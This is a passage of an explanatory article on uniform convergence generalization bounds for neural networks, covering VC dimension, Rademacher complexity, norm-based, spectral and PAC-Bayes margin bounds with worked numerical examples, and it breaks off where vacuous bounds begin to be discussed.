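# Uniform convergence bounds for neural network classifiers, and the counterexamples to them

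## Training error, true error and uniform convergence

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule learned from examples will work on new ones. In this theory, a uniform convergence bound guarantees that, with high probability over the choice of training examples, all classifiers in a family simultaneously have error rates on new data close to their error rates on the training data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, call uniform convergence the most widely used tool in learning theory, and most of the published bounds for neural networks use it.

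Modern neural networks often have far more adjustable weights than training examples, and uniform convergence bounds for such networks are usually too large to be informative. Researchers have also found two kinds of counterexample. One is a data set on which a good classifier fails completely. The other is a pair of networks with the same bound, although one predicts well and the other badly. Some results are more encouraging. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) cite work on both sides and judge that whether explanations based on uniform convergence apply to practical networks "remains unclear after much investigation".

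### Examples, errors and the gap

The setting is simple. Some fixed probability distribution D produces labelled examples (x, y), where x might be the pixels of a photograph and y the label "cat" or "no cat". A learner receives m examples, drawn independently from D. These form the training set S. The learner never sees D itself. A classifier h is any rule that assigns a label to every possible input, and three numbers describe how well it does:

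- The true error, err_D(h), also called the risk, is the probability that h mislabels a fresh example from D.
- The training error, err_S(h), is the fraction of the m training examples that h mislabels.
- The generalization gap is the true error minus the training error.

A classifier that gets 2% of its training examples wrong and 7% of new ones has a gap of 0.05. The gap can also be negative, if the training examples happened to be harder for that classifier than new ones.

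We can observe only the training error. A bound on the gap between it and the true error lets us draw conclusions about the true error, but does not guarantee that the true error is low. A rule that answers "cat" to everything has almost no gap, but it may still be wrong half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues note that uniform convergence protects against overfitting (doing much worse on fresh data than on training data) but not against underfitting (doing badly on the training data).

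### Neural network classifiers

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights, and every layer except the last then applies a simple nonlinear function φ, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A three-layer network computes f(x) = W₃ φ(W₂ φ(W₁ x)), where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the weight matrices. The output is one score per class, and the network's label is the class with the highest score.

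The margin on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, so it is negative when the network misclassifies the example. If a network gives a photograph of a cat scores of 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "fox", the margin is 3.

Gradient descent is the usual way to find the weights. The weights start at random values. Each step computes how a loss, a smooth stand-in for the training error, would change with each weight, then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent does the same with a small batch of examples at each step.

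A network is overparameterized when it has so much capacity relative to the number of examples that many different settings of the weights fit the data. The usual rule of thumb is more weights than examples. A classifier that fits every training example exactly is an interpolating classifier. (Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, notes that the word originally meant zero squared error, and that deep learning researchers now use it for zero classification error.)

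As Nagarajan points out, deep learning contradicts all the older advice for avoiding overfitting, which was to use a model with fewer parameters than examples, penalize large weights, or stop training before the fit became perfect. The best networks have far more parameters than examples and do reasonably well even without explicit penalties, and practitioners routinely keep training them after the training error reaches zero. Some of the many weight settings that fit the training data merely memorize it, and the training error doesn't distinguish these from the settings that generalize well.

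### One classifier, fixed before the data

The easy case is a single classifier h chosen before any data are drawn. For each training example, we record a 1 if h gets it wrong and a 0 if h gets it right. These m values are independent flips of a biased coin that lands on 1 with probability err_D(h), and their average is err_S(h). We therefore need to know how far the average of m coin flips can stray from its expected value.

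Wassily Hoeffding answered it in 1963. MathWorld's *Hoeffding Inequality* gives the general form, for independent variables that each stay within a known range. For zeros and ones it becomes:

P( |err_S(h) − err_D(h)| ≥ t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²)

Set the right-hand side equal to δ, the chance of failure one is willing to accept, and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − δ, the training error and the true error differ by at most

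√( ln(2/δ) / (2m) ).

For m = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69 and the bound is about 0.014. Four times as many examples would halve the bound. It does not depend on the size of the classifier, so it is the same for a network with a billion weights as for a rule with one, provided that nobody used these examples to choose the classifier.

That proviso excludes every trained classifier. The inequality holds for each fixed h, but it need not hold for the trained network, because training chooses h using the sample. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, give an example where it fails. Inputs are drawn uniformly from a square of area 2, and the correct label is 1 inside an inner square of area 1 and 0 outside it. The learner returns a lookup table that gives the recorded label for each training point and 0 for every other point. Its training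 error is zero on every possible training set. A fresh point is almost surely not in the table, and half of the fresh points have label 1, so the true error is 1/2 and the gap is 1/2 for every m.

Hoeffding's inequality still holds here. The lookup table built from one training set will have an error close to 1/2 on a second, independent one, consistent with the inequality. For each fixed table, training sets that give a misleading estimate of its true error are very rare. But the set the table was built from is one of them, and the learner always pairs the table with that set. Nagarajan makes the general point that the inequality limits how common misleading training sets are for each classifier but does not identify them, so it cannot rule out that every training set is misleading about the classifier learned from it.

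Much milder selection is enough to break the bound. Suppose 1,000 classifiers each label inputs according to their own table of coin flips, fixed in advance, so that each has a true error of essentially 1/2. On 10,000 examples, the chance that any particular classifier has a training error more than 0.0136 below 1/2 is about 0.3%. On average, about three of the 1,000 will have a training error that low, and a learner that picks the lowest training error will pick one of them. The 95% guarantee for a single classifier therefore fails for the selected classifier about 96% of the time.

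Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began working together in 1962 at what is now the Institute of Control Sciences in Moscow. Their first guarantees included a correction for the number of decision rules the learner could choose from. *Alexey Chervonenkis's Bibliography* (Gammerman and Vovk, 2015) describes how distinguished colleagues made this mistake, thinking the correction unnecessary because a probability statement true of all rules had to be true of the chosen one. In the summer of 1965, Chervonenkis replied that the chance of a random person in Moscow having syphilis might be one in 100,000, but that it is much higher in a Moscow venereal clinic, and that searching for the best rule is like going to the clinic. His opponent, Yakov Khurgin, objected that the two were demanding *uniform* convergence. Chervonenkis agreed, and the term has been used since.

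### A bound for every member of a family

The remedy is to demand more before seeing the data. Let H be a family of classifiers that contains everything the learner might return. Instead of asking that each member be safe on most training sets, ask that on most training sets every member be safe. Nagarajan and Kolter define the two-sided uniform convergence bound as the smallest number ε for which

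P( for every h in H, |err_D(h) − err_S(h)| ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The one-sided version, which Nagarajan uses in his thesis, drops the absolute value:

P( for every h in H, err_D(h) − err_S(h) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

Both statements put "for every h in H" inside the probability, whereas Hoeffding's inequality puts it outside. With it inside, a good training set is one on which every member of H has a small gap, including the member the learner picks, however it makes that choice.

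A guarantee needs only the one-sided version, since it doesn't matter if a classifier does better on new data than on old. Vapnik and Chervonenkis later found separate necessary and sufficient conditions for this version. The two-sided version also rules out a sample error far above the true error. This extra requirement will matter for the first kind of counterexample, where a classifier with a low true error gets nearly everything wrong on one particular data set.

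For a finite family, the proof takes one more step than the proof for a single classifier. It uses the union bound, the fact that the probability of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities:

1. For one fixed h, Hoeffding's inequality says that a training set misleads by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2mε²).
2. There are |H| classifiers in the family, so the probability that the training set misleads about at least one of them is at most 2|H| exp(−2mε²).
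3. Set this equal to δ and solve for ε.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in H has a training error within

√( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

of its true error. The only new term is ln|H|, the price of being allowed to search. With m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 again, a family of 1,000 classifiers has a bound of about 0.023, against 0.014 for a single one. A family of a million has about 0.030. The one-sided bound replaces ln(2/δ) by ln(1/δ), which hardly changes these figures.

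The bound depends on the size of H only through its logarithm, but families of networks are so large that even the logarithm is large. If it takes b bits to name a member of H, then ln|H| is about 0.69b. A computer stores each weight with finitely many bits, so the networks of a given architecture form a finite family, and the theorem applies to them. At 64 bits per weight and 10,000 examples, though, the bound passes 1 at around 450 weights. No gap can exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous beyond that point.

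Classifiers with no training errors get a better rate. A classifier whose true error exceeds ε labels m independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm). Apply the union bound as before, and with probability at least 1 − δ every member of H that fits the whole training set has a true error of at most

(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m.

For 1,000 classifiers and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.001, far below 0.023. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains that the bound improves because the argument only has to rule out a bad classifier classifying all m examples correctly, without accurately estimating any classifier's error. This was also Vapnik and Chervonenkis's first result, from 1963. The bound is one-sided and seems well suited to interpolating networks because they make no training errors, but its numerator still contains ln|H|.

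The theorem requires H itself to be fixed before the data arrive, a condition that is easy to overlook. Ebtekar and colleagues give a small example of what happens otherwise. A learner must find a function on the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic modulo 19, from the observations f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The rule f(x) = x fits, and so does f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), which sends 0 to 9. The family of linear rules has 361 members and doesn't include this cubic. Freezing the cubic's two leading coefficients and letting the other two vary gives another family of 361 rules, which does include it. The theorem's bound would be the same for both families, and better still for a family containing only the cubic. But the theorem doesn't cover the second family, because its frozen coefficients came from the observations. If someone had proposed that family beforehand, its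 guarantee would have been as good as the linear family's.

For families with infinitely many members, such as all networks with real-valued weights, one can count the distinct ways in which the family labels a finite sample instead of counting the classifiers. Vapnik and Chervonenkis found this in July 1966, announced it in 1968 and published full proofs in 1971. Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013) contrasts the law of large numbers, which is used to estimate the probability of one event, with their uniform law, which covers an infinite family of events at the same time. Bottou calls the three-page announcement "the true beginnings of Statistical Learning Theory". VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, two standard measures of a family's richness, take the place of ln|H| in bounds for infinite families.

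A uniform bound can never be smaller than the gap between training error and true error for the worst classifier in the family. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (2020) points out that a single classifier with a low training error and a high true error therefore makes the bound too pessimistic for all the others, including the one that training returns. One can explicitly construct such a classifier for realistic networks.

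### Why not just use a test set?

In practice, people judge a network by training it on some of the labelled examples and measuring its error on the rest, rather than by a uniform convergence bound. The trained network does not depend on the held-out examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it as it would to a classifier fixed in advance. With 10,000 held-out examples, the measured error is within 0.014 of the true error, with 95% confidence, for a network of any size. For a large network, no bound computed from the training data alone is nearly this tight without a great deal of extra work.

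The guarantee weakens once people use the held-out set to choose between networks. If somebody trains 1,000 networks and compares them on the same 10,000 held-out examples, the networks form a finite family, and the bound for the winner is again 0.023. If the scores also influence which networks to train next, the list is no longer fixed in advance and that calculation no longer applies. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) classes this repeated reuse as a violation of the condition that the evaluation data and the tested model be independent. Earlier studies cited in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) found that choosing a model on a held-out set and then reporting its score on the same set makes the model look better than it is.

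A fresh test set is enough to measure the true error, but it doesn't explain why the error is low. Nagarajan paraphrases the held-out guarantee as saying that the learner does well on unseen data because it does well on held-out data. This is no explanation, since the learner had no access to the held-out data either. He proposes that an explanation should use no more information than the learner had. A uniform convergence bound computed from the training set meets this requirement. If the bound is small, it also gives a reason for the low error, which is that the learner fitted the data with a member of a family too limited to fit them by accident. Applying this reasoning to a neural network requires first specifying the family.

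## Families of networks and the bounds proved for them

The oldest way to assign a finite size to an infinite family of networks is to count the labellings it can produce on a sample. Later measures depend on the magnitude of the weights and little or not at all on their number.

### Counting labellings

A threshold classifier on the real line outputs 1 to the right of its threshold and 0 to the left. There are infinitely many thresholds, but on m distinct points they produce only m + 1 labellings, because moving a threshold changes the labelling only when it crosses a point. The growth function Π_H(m) of a family H is the largest number of distinct labellings that H produces on any m points, which is at most 2^m. A family shatters a set of m points if it produces all 2^m labellings of that set. Its VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set it shatters, or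 infinity if it shatters arbitrarily large sets.

Thresholds have VC dimension 1, since no threshold labels the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3, because they shatter any three points that do not lie on a line, but no set of four.

If the VC dimension is a finite number d, then for m ≥ d the growth function is at most (em/d)^d. Its logarithm is at most about d ln(m/d), which replaces ln|H| in the bound. The resulting bound on the gap is of order √(d ln(m/d) / m) for every data distribution. The survey *Deep learning* (2021) also shows that for some distributions the largest gap in the family is at least of order √(d/m), so the bound can't be improved much without assumptions about the data.

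The VC dimension can be far larger than the number of weights. Classifiers that output the sign of sin(wx) have one weight, w, but infinite VC dimension, because a fast enough oscillation can match any labelling of suitably chosen points. *Deep learning* uses this to show how sensitive the VC dimension is to small changes in the activation function. Adding an arbitrarily small sine wave to the ReLU gives a two-layer network with one adjustable weight an infinite VC dimension.

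In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that ReLU networks with p weights and L layers have VC dimension at most of order pL ln p, and that some reach order pL ln(p/L). They proved the lower bound by constructing networks that store labels in the binary digits of their weights. The first layer uses one part of the input to select a weight, and the remaining layers extract the digit specified by the other part. Extra layers allow each weight to hold more usable digits, which is why the lower bound depends on depth.

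This covers the first structural family, all networks of a fixed architecture. For L fully connected layers of N units each, p is about LN², and the bound on the gap is of order √(L²N²/m), ignoring logarithms. The bound is small only when there are many more examples than weights. If the architecture can produce every labelling of the training inputs, the number of labellings is 2^m, the same as for the set of all functions, and the bound does not depend on any other property of the networks.

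### Fitting random signs

Rademacher complexity replaces the count with a measure of how well the family can fit noise. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and let ε₁, …, ε_m be independent fair coin flips with the same two values. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a family F on the training set S is

R̂_S(F) = E_ε [ max over f in F of (1/m) Σ ε_i f(x_i) ].

(If there is no largest value, the least upper bound is used.) For classifiers, the sum is the fraction of random labels matched minus the fraction missed. A single classifier has complexity 0, and a family that shatters the training inputs has complexity 1. If the best member typically matches 60% of the random labels, the complexity is 0.2. Unlike the VC dimension, this quantity depends on the inputs, and it is also defined for families of real-valued scores.

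The link to the gap comes from an argument called symmetrization. Let G(S) be the largest value of err_D(h) − err_S(h) over the family H.

1. Replacing one training example changes every err_S(h) by at most 1/m, so it changes G(S) by at most 1/m. McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to functions of this kind, then keeps G(S) below its average plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)) with probability at least 1 − δ. Only the average of G(S) remains to be bounded.
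2. Introduce a second sample S′ of m fresh examples. Nobody collects this "ghost sample"; it exists only in the proof. The true error err_D(h) is the average of err_S′(h). Since the maximum of an average is at most the average of the maximum, the average of G(S) is at most the average, over both samples, of the largest err_S′(h) − err_S(h).
3. The i-th examples of S and S′ have the same distribution, so exchanging them leaves this average unchanged. An exchange flips the sign of the i-th term in the difference. We can therefore decide each exchange by a coin flip, which multiplies the i-th term by the random sign ε_i.
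4. Split the sum into the part from S′ and the part from S. Each part contributes at most the Rademacher complexity of the mistakes, meaning the functions that are 1 where h errs and 0 elsewhere. The total is at most twice that complexity.

With labels of ±1, the mistake function is (1 − y h(x))/2. The constant averages out, and ε_i y_i is just another random sign, so the complexity of the mistakes is half that of H. Write R_m(H) for the average of R̂_S(H) over training sets. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

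err_D(h) ≤ err_S(h) + R_m(H) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

A second use of McDiarmid's inequality replaces R_m(H) by its value on the actual training set and slightly enlarges the last term.

The complexity is at most √(2 ln Π_H(m) / m), where Π_H(m) is the labelling count. For thresholds and 10,000 examples, this limit is about 0.043, and with δ = 0.05 the whole bound on the gap is about 0.055.

Rademacher complexity also bounds the gap from below. *Deep learning* states that the average of the largest two-sided gap is at least half the complexity of the mistakes, minus √(ln 2/(2m)), and at most twice that complexity. Its definition of the complexity takes the absolute value of the sum. If the complexity stays large, no proof can give a small two-sided bound for the same family, so getting one requires changing the family.

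### Limiting the weights

In the 1990s, researchers had success with overparameterized neural networks and with related kinds of classifier. For some of the related methods, they noticed that accuracy on new data could keep improving as they added parameters, even after the classifier got every training example right. *Deep learning* describes how this motivated bounds that depend on the size of the weights. The simplest case is a linear score f(x) = w·x, where the weight vector w has length at most Λ and every input has length at most B. The best w points in the direction of Σ ε_i x_i, so the complexity is Λ/m times the average length of that sum. Random signs make most of the sum cancel, and its average length is at most B√m. The complexity is therefore at most

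ΛB / √m,

whether w has ten coordinates or ten million.

A similar bound holds for two-layer networks if each of the n input coordinates lies between −1 and 1, the absolute values of each hidden unit's incoming weights add up to at most b, and the absolute values of all the outgoing weights add up to at most 1. For a sigmoid nonlinearity, *Deep learning* bounds the complexity by b√(2 ln(2n)/m), with any number of hidden units. The bound doesn't depend on the width because the output is a weighted average of hidden units (some with their signs reversed), and an average cannot fit random signs better than its best component does. With b = 10, 784 inputs and 60,000 examples, the bound is about 0.16.

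Bounds get looser with depth because the limits on successive layers multiply. *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (2015) bounded the Rademacher complexity of deep networks under various limits on the weight norms. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017) point out in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks* that those bounds grow exponentially with depth, and that this growth is unavoidable in the worst case.

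To compute the **path norm** of a ReLU network, we multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input to an output, then add up the products. If we multiply a hidden unit's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but ordinary weight norms, such as the sum of squared weights, change. The path norm stays the same because the factors of 10 cancel on every path.

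Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two classes, whose weight matrices are

W₁ = ( 2 0 ; 0 1 ) and W₂ = ( 1 −1 ; −1 1 ),

with a semicolon between rows. Two of its paths have the product 2 and two have the product 1, so its path norm is 6.

For a two-layer ReLU network with a single output and path norm at most P, the bound follows from the averaging argument. If each hidden unit is rescaled so that the absolute values of its incoming weights sum to 1, the absolute values of all the outgoing weights sum to at most P. The complexity is then at most 2P√(2 ln(2n)/m), again for any width. Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *Capacity Control of ReLU Neural Networks by Basis-path Norm*, objected that different paths share weights, so their values are not independent, and the path norm in effect counts some of them repeatedly. They proved a bound that uses only a linearly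 independent group of paths, and found that it matched the measured generalization of ReLU networks more closely than earlier measures did.

**Distance from initialization.** The random starting weights do not depend on the training data, so a family can be centred on them. In the linear case, let w = w₀ + v, where w₀ is the starting point and v has length at most Λ. The w₀ term adds the same amount to the random-sign sum for every member of the family, and that amount averages to zero. The complexity is therefore still at most ΛB/√m, where Λ now limits how far training can move the weights. This bound is much smaller than one based on the length of w if the starting weights are large and training moves them only a little. In a deep network the layers multiply one another, so the starting weights do not drop out as completely.

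### Margins and the ramp loss

The norm bounds above limit the complexity of a network's scores but not of its labels. Dividing the last weight matrix by a large constant puts the network into a family with small norms without changing any label. The small-norm networks of a given architecture therefore produce every labelling that the architecture can produce, so a norm limit cannot improve a bound stated purely in terms of classification errors. The limit is useful only when the bound also takes into account the margin, which is the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the highest other score.

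The ramp loss does this. For a chosen threshold γ > 0, it equals

- 1 if the margin is 0 or less,
- 1 − margin/γ if the margin is between 0 and γ,
- 0 if the margin is γ or more.

With γ = 4, a correctly classified photograph with margin 3 has a ramp loss of 0.25.

The ordinary error jumps from 1 to 0 as the margin passes zero, so an arbitrarily small change in the scores can change it completely. The ramp loss changes by at most 1/γ per unit of margin. A result called the contraction inequality then applies: passing every function in a family through a fixed function of slope at most c multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most c. (The version with absolute values has an extra factor of 2.) In the two-class case, with a single score f(x) and margin y f(x), the argument runs as follows:

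1. The true error is at most the average ramp loss on fresh data, since the ramp loss is 1 on every mistake.
2. By symmetrization and contraction, the average ramp loss on fresh data exceeds its average on the training set by at most (2/γ) R_m(F) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), for every f in F simultaneously.
3. The average ramp loss on the training set is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below γ.

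A larger γ shrinks the complexity term but leaves more training examples below the threshold. If a network classifies most of its training data by a wide margin, few examples fall below the threshold even when γ is large. The result is one-sided because steps 1 and 3 each replace a quantity with a larger one.

The margin must be measured relative to the size of the weights. Nagarajan writes out a bound without this normalization and notes that it would be invalid. Multiplying the last layer of an interpolating network by a large number increases all its training margins by the same factor. The unnormalized bound would then fall towards zero, although the network's labels and true error would stay the same. In a valid bound, the norm of the weights grows too and cancels the effect. Any norm product that scales with the scores does this, including the product of Frobenius norms used in later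 experiments.

### Spectral complexity

The best-known margin bound for deep networks is due to Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network f of the given depth and every γ > 0 satisfy

err_D(f) ≤ (fraction of training examples with margin at most γ) + Õ( ‖X‖ R_W ln N / (γm) + √(ln(1/δ)/m) ).

Here N is the largest number of units in any layer, counting the inputs as a layer, and ‖X‖ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs. The symbol Õ hides constants and logarithms. If every input has length B, then ‖X‖/m is B/√m and the main term is proportional to B R_W/(γ√m). The remaining quantity, R_W, is the spectral complexity:

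R_W = ( ∏ ρ_i ‖W_i‖_σ ) · ( Σ ( ‖W_i − M_i‖₂,₁ / ‖W_i‖_σ )^(2/3) )^(3/2),

with the product and the sum running over the layers. Its ingredients are:

- ‖W_i‖_σ, the spectral norm, is the largest factor by which the matrix W_i can stretch a vector.
- ρ_i is the largest factor by which the nonlinearity after layer i can enlarge the difference between two of its inputs. For the ReLU it is 1.
- The product of these over all layers limits how far the scores can move when the input moves by one unit.
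- M_i is a reference matrix that one must choose before seeing the data. Zero is the simplest choice. Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix for residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its own input. Taking M_i to be the initial weights gives a bound in terms of distance from initialization, although the spectral norms still involve the full W_i.
- ‖·‖₂,₁, as used here, is the sum over the units in a layer of the lengths of their incoming weight vectors. Divided by the spectral norm, it measures how widely the weights are spread. With M_i = 0, the ratio is 1 for a matrix with a single non-zero row and N for the N-by-N identity matrix.
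- The exponents 2/3 and 3/2 come from dividing the approximation error in the proof among the layers in the best way. If L layers all have the same ratio r, the second bracket equals L^(3/2) r.

In the two-layer network from the path-norm example, with M₁ = M₂ = 0, W₁ has spectral norm 2 and rows of lengths 2 and 1, so its ratio is (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5. W₂ also has spectral norm 2, and its two rows each have length √2, so its ratio is 2√2/2 ≈ 1.41. The product of the spectral norms is 4, and the second bracket is (1.5^(2/3) + 1.41^(2/3))^(3/2) ≈ 4.12, which gives R_W ≈ 16.5.

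On the input (1, 0), this network gives the classes scores of 2 and −2, so the margin is 4 if the first class is correct. On (0, 1), the scores are −1 and 1, so the margin is 2 if the second class is correct. The normalized margins are 4/16.5 ≈ 0.24 and 2/16.5 ≈ 0.12. Doubling W₂ doubles both the margins and R_W, so the normalized margins stay the same. With 10,000 inputs of length 1 and γ = 2, ‖X‖R_W/(γm) is about 0.08, but the proof's explicit constants and logarithms multiply it by about 900.

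Spectral complexity depends on both the function and the weights used to represent it. If we duplicate both hidden units and halve all the outgoing weights, the network computes the same scores. The product of spectral norms is still 4 and the path norm is still 6, but the ratio for the first layer rises to 2.12 and R_W rises to about 19.9.

The proof replaces the family with a cover at scale ε, which is a finite list of outputs on the training inputs such that every network in the family comes within ε of some entry. For a single layer, one can approximate the output by an average of k simple matrices from a fixed list, where k is proportional to the squared norm of the weights divided by ε². Counting the possible averages gives the size of the cover. The proof then combines the covers for successive layers. Later layers multiply the error from an earlier layer by at most the product of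 their spectral norms, which is why that product appears in the bound. A standard integral over all scales converts the sizes of the covers into a bound on Rademacher complexity. The number of classes does not appear explicitly in the bound because the cover handles all the scores together.

Bartlett and colleagues also proved that the product of spectral norms is unavoidable in a bound for ReLU networks limited only by that product. Such a family includes all linear functions of comparable norm, so its complexity is at least proportional to the product. They did not prove a matching lower bound for the second bracket.

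They then trained AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The raw margins looked alike in both cases, but after division by the spectral complexity, the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between training and test error had levelled off, and dividing by the margins removed this growth. These results show that the measure responds to how hard a labelling is to fit, but not that it can rank networks trained on the same labels.

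### From fixed limits to the trained network's own norms

The theorem above puts no limits on the norms, but Bartlett and colleagues first prove a bound for a family that has them. They fix a limit on the size of the data, limits on the two norms of every layer, and the value of γ, then bound the error of all networks within those limits. Nobody knows before training which limits the trained network will meet, and choosing them afterwards to fit the network would make the family depend on the data.

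The solution is to prove many bounds in advance. With a single norm, it goes like this:

1. Let H₁ contain the networks with norm at most 1, H₂ those with norm at most 2, and so on. Each family contains the previous one.
2. Allow the bound for H_k to fail with probability δ/(k(k + 1)). Over all k, these probabilities add up to δ.
3. By the union bound, the bounds for all the levels hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.
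4. After training, compute the network's norm and use the bound for the smallest level that contains it.

Covering every level k adds a term ln(k(k + 1)) to ln(1/δ) under the square root. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, a network at level 100 has a confidence term of 0.025, compared with 0.012 for a single family fixed in advance. Rounding also loosens the bound slightly, since a network with norm 99.2 has to use the limit 100. Bartlett and colleagues lay a grid over the margin, the size of the data and both norms of every layer, then replace each limit by the network's actual value plus a rounding term.

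The same construction works for any ordering of classifiers chosen beforehand, such as by description length. To use it in training, *Deep learning* considers a learner that minimizes the training error plus a penalty equal to the bound for the classifier's level. If all the bounds hold, then for every level, the learner's true error is at most the lowest true error in that level plus twice that level's penalty.

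### The PAC-Bayes route

PAC-Bayes bounds start from a probability distribution over classifiers. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) David McAllester introduced them in the late 1990s. Before seeing the data, choose a distribution P over classifiers, called the prior. After training, choose another distribution Q, called the posterior, which may depend on the data in any way. In the form that Neyshabur and colleagues use, with probability at least 1 − δ,

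average true error under Q ≤ average training error under Q + 2√( 2(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1) ).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far the posterior Q departs from P. If P gives equal probability to each member of a finite family H and Q puts all its probability on one of them, the divergence is ln|H|, the same term as in the finite-family bound. The divergence is smaller if Q is spread over many good classifiers.

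Neyshabur and colleagues turned this into a bound for an ordinary, non-random network:

1. The prior draws every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The posterior adds the same noise to the trained weights. The divergence is then the sum of the squared trained weights divided by 2σ², so more noise makes it smaller.
2. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, the noise changes every score by less than γ/4 on all inputs. The margins then change by less than γ/2, and the noisy network's errors at a margin of γ/2 can stand in for the trained network's errors.
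3. If the noise adds a matrix U_i to W_i, and no U_i has spectral norm above ‖W_i‖_σ/L, the scores change by at most eB (∏‖W_i‖_σ) Σ ‖U_i‖_σ/‖W_i‖_σ, where e ≈ 2.718. A network with a large product of spectral norms therefore tolerates little noise.
4. Choose the largest σ that satisfies step 2 and substitute it into the divergence. Since σ may not depend on the trained weights, the proof fixes a grid of values in advance and takes a union bound over them.

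The result bounds the true error by the fraction of training examples with margin at most γ plus a term of order

√( ( B²L²N ln(LN) Φ + ln(Lm/δ) ) / (γ²m) ), where Φ = ∏‖W_i‖_σ² · Σ ‖W_i‖_F²/‖W_i‖_σ².

The Frobenius norm ‖W_i‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W_i. The product of spectral norms appears again, derived by a different and much shorter argument.

The PAC-Bayes proof is shorter, but its bound is no better. Bartlett and colleagues derived the PAC-Bayes bound from their own, up to logarithmic factors, and Neyshabur and colleagues agree that the revised 2017 margin bound is always at least as good. For the small network above, the PAC-Bayes quantity corresponding to R_W is about 17.0, compared with 16.5 for R_W.

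Neyshabur and colleagues also compared their bound with the VC bound in the most favourable case, where B²∏‖W_i‖_σ²/γ² is of constant size. Even then, theirs is smaller only if the Frobenius norm of a typical layer is well below √(N/L) times its spectral norm. Random matrices do not meet this condition, so the weights must have some structure, such as many similar units or low rank.

Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, generalize this derivation. The 2017 proof adds equal, independent noise to every weight, although some directions in weight space affect the scores far more than others. They describe these differences by a sensitivity matrix A and require that noise u change no score by more than the length of Au. They then choose the shape of the noise to minimize an upper bound on the divergence, which leads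 to less noise in sensitive directions. Different forms of A give different bounds:

- If A treats all directions within a layer alike, N² replaces the factor N ln(LN). By their own comparison, this is better for deep networks and worse for wide ones.
- If only K directions per layer matter, where K is the number of classes, the factor is K.
- For convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image, norms of the filters replace norms of the much larger weight matrices.

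For a network with 10 layers of 1,000 units and 10 classes, the first option gives a main term about 10 times larger than that of the 2017 PAC-Bayes bound, and the second gives one about 30 times smaller, ignoring constants. But the second option requires the same few directions to account for the change in the scores on every possible input, a strong condition that a general network need not meet. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that without this structure, only the first option applies. Both options keep the factor Φ, which includes the product of squared spectral norms.

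### Do network-specific bounds count as uniform convergence?

Nagarajan and Kolter's definition of uniform convergence uses one number ε for a whole family of networks. The 2017 margin bound gives each network its own number, computed from its weights and training margins, so whether it is a uniform convergence bound depends on how strictly one reads the definition.

Strictly, a network-specific bound is not a uniform convergence bound. The smallest ε that covers every network of a large architecture may be close to 1, while the network-specific bound could in principle be small for networks with small norms and large margins. One network in the architecture that generalizes badly therefore does not refute the bound for the others.

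Under a broader definition, this guarantee is a uniform convergence bound, because it holds for all networks at once, with "for every network" inside the probability. Its proof applies a uniform convergence bound at each level and then a union bound over the levels. Dividing each network's gap by its own allowance restores a single number, since the guarantee then limits that ratio to 1 for every network.

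The broader reading is relevant for counterexamples that target a level rather than the whole architecture. All networks with the same norms and the same training margins get the same bound. If one of them has a true error of 40%, then whenever the guarantee holds, their shared bound is at least 40%, even for a network whose true error is 2%.

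## Why the bounds come out vacuous

For most trained networks, the bounds above guarantee only that the true error is at most some number greater than 1. The true error cannot exceed 1 anyway, so the theorems are correct but uninformative.

### What "vacuous" means

A bound on the true error is vacuous if it is no lower than the error rate of guessing. A bound of 0.6 is vacuous for two equally common classes, where guessing is wrong half the time, but informative for the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10, where guessing is wrong 90% of the time. The bound on the true error is the training error plus the bound on the gap, so for an interpolating classifier, which has zero training error, it equals the bound on the gap.

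By the standard papers often use, a bound can be non-vacuous and still be worse than a coin flip. Nagarajan and Kolter, for example, count any bound below 1 as non-vacuous. *Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) adds a second label, "non-trivial", which for two classes means below 50%.

A bound can have other faults, whether or not it is vacuous:

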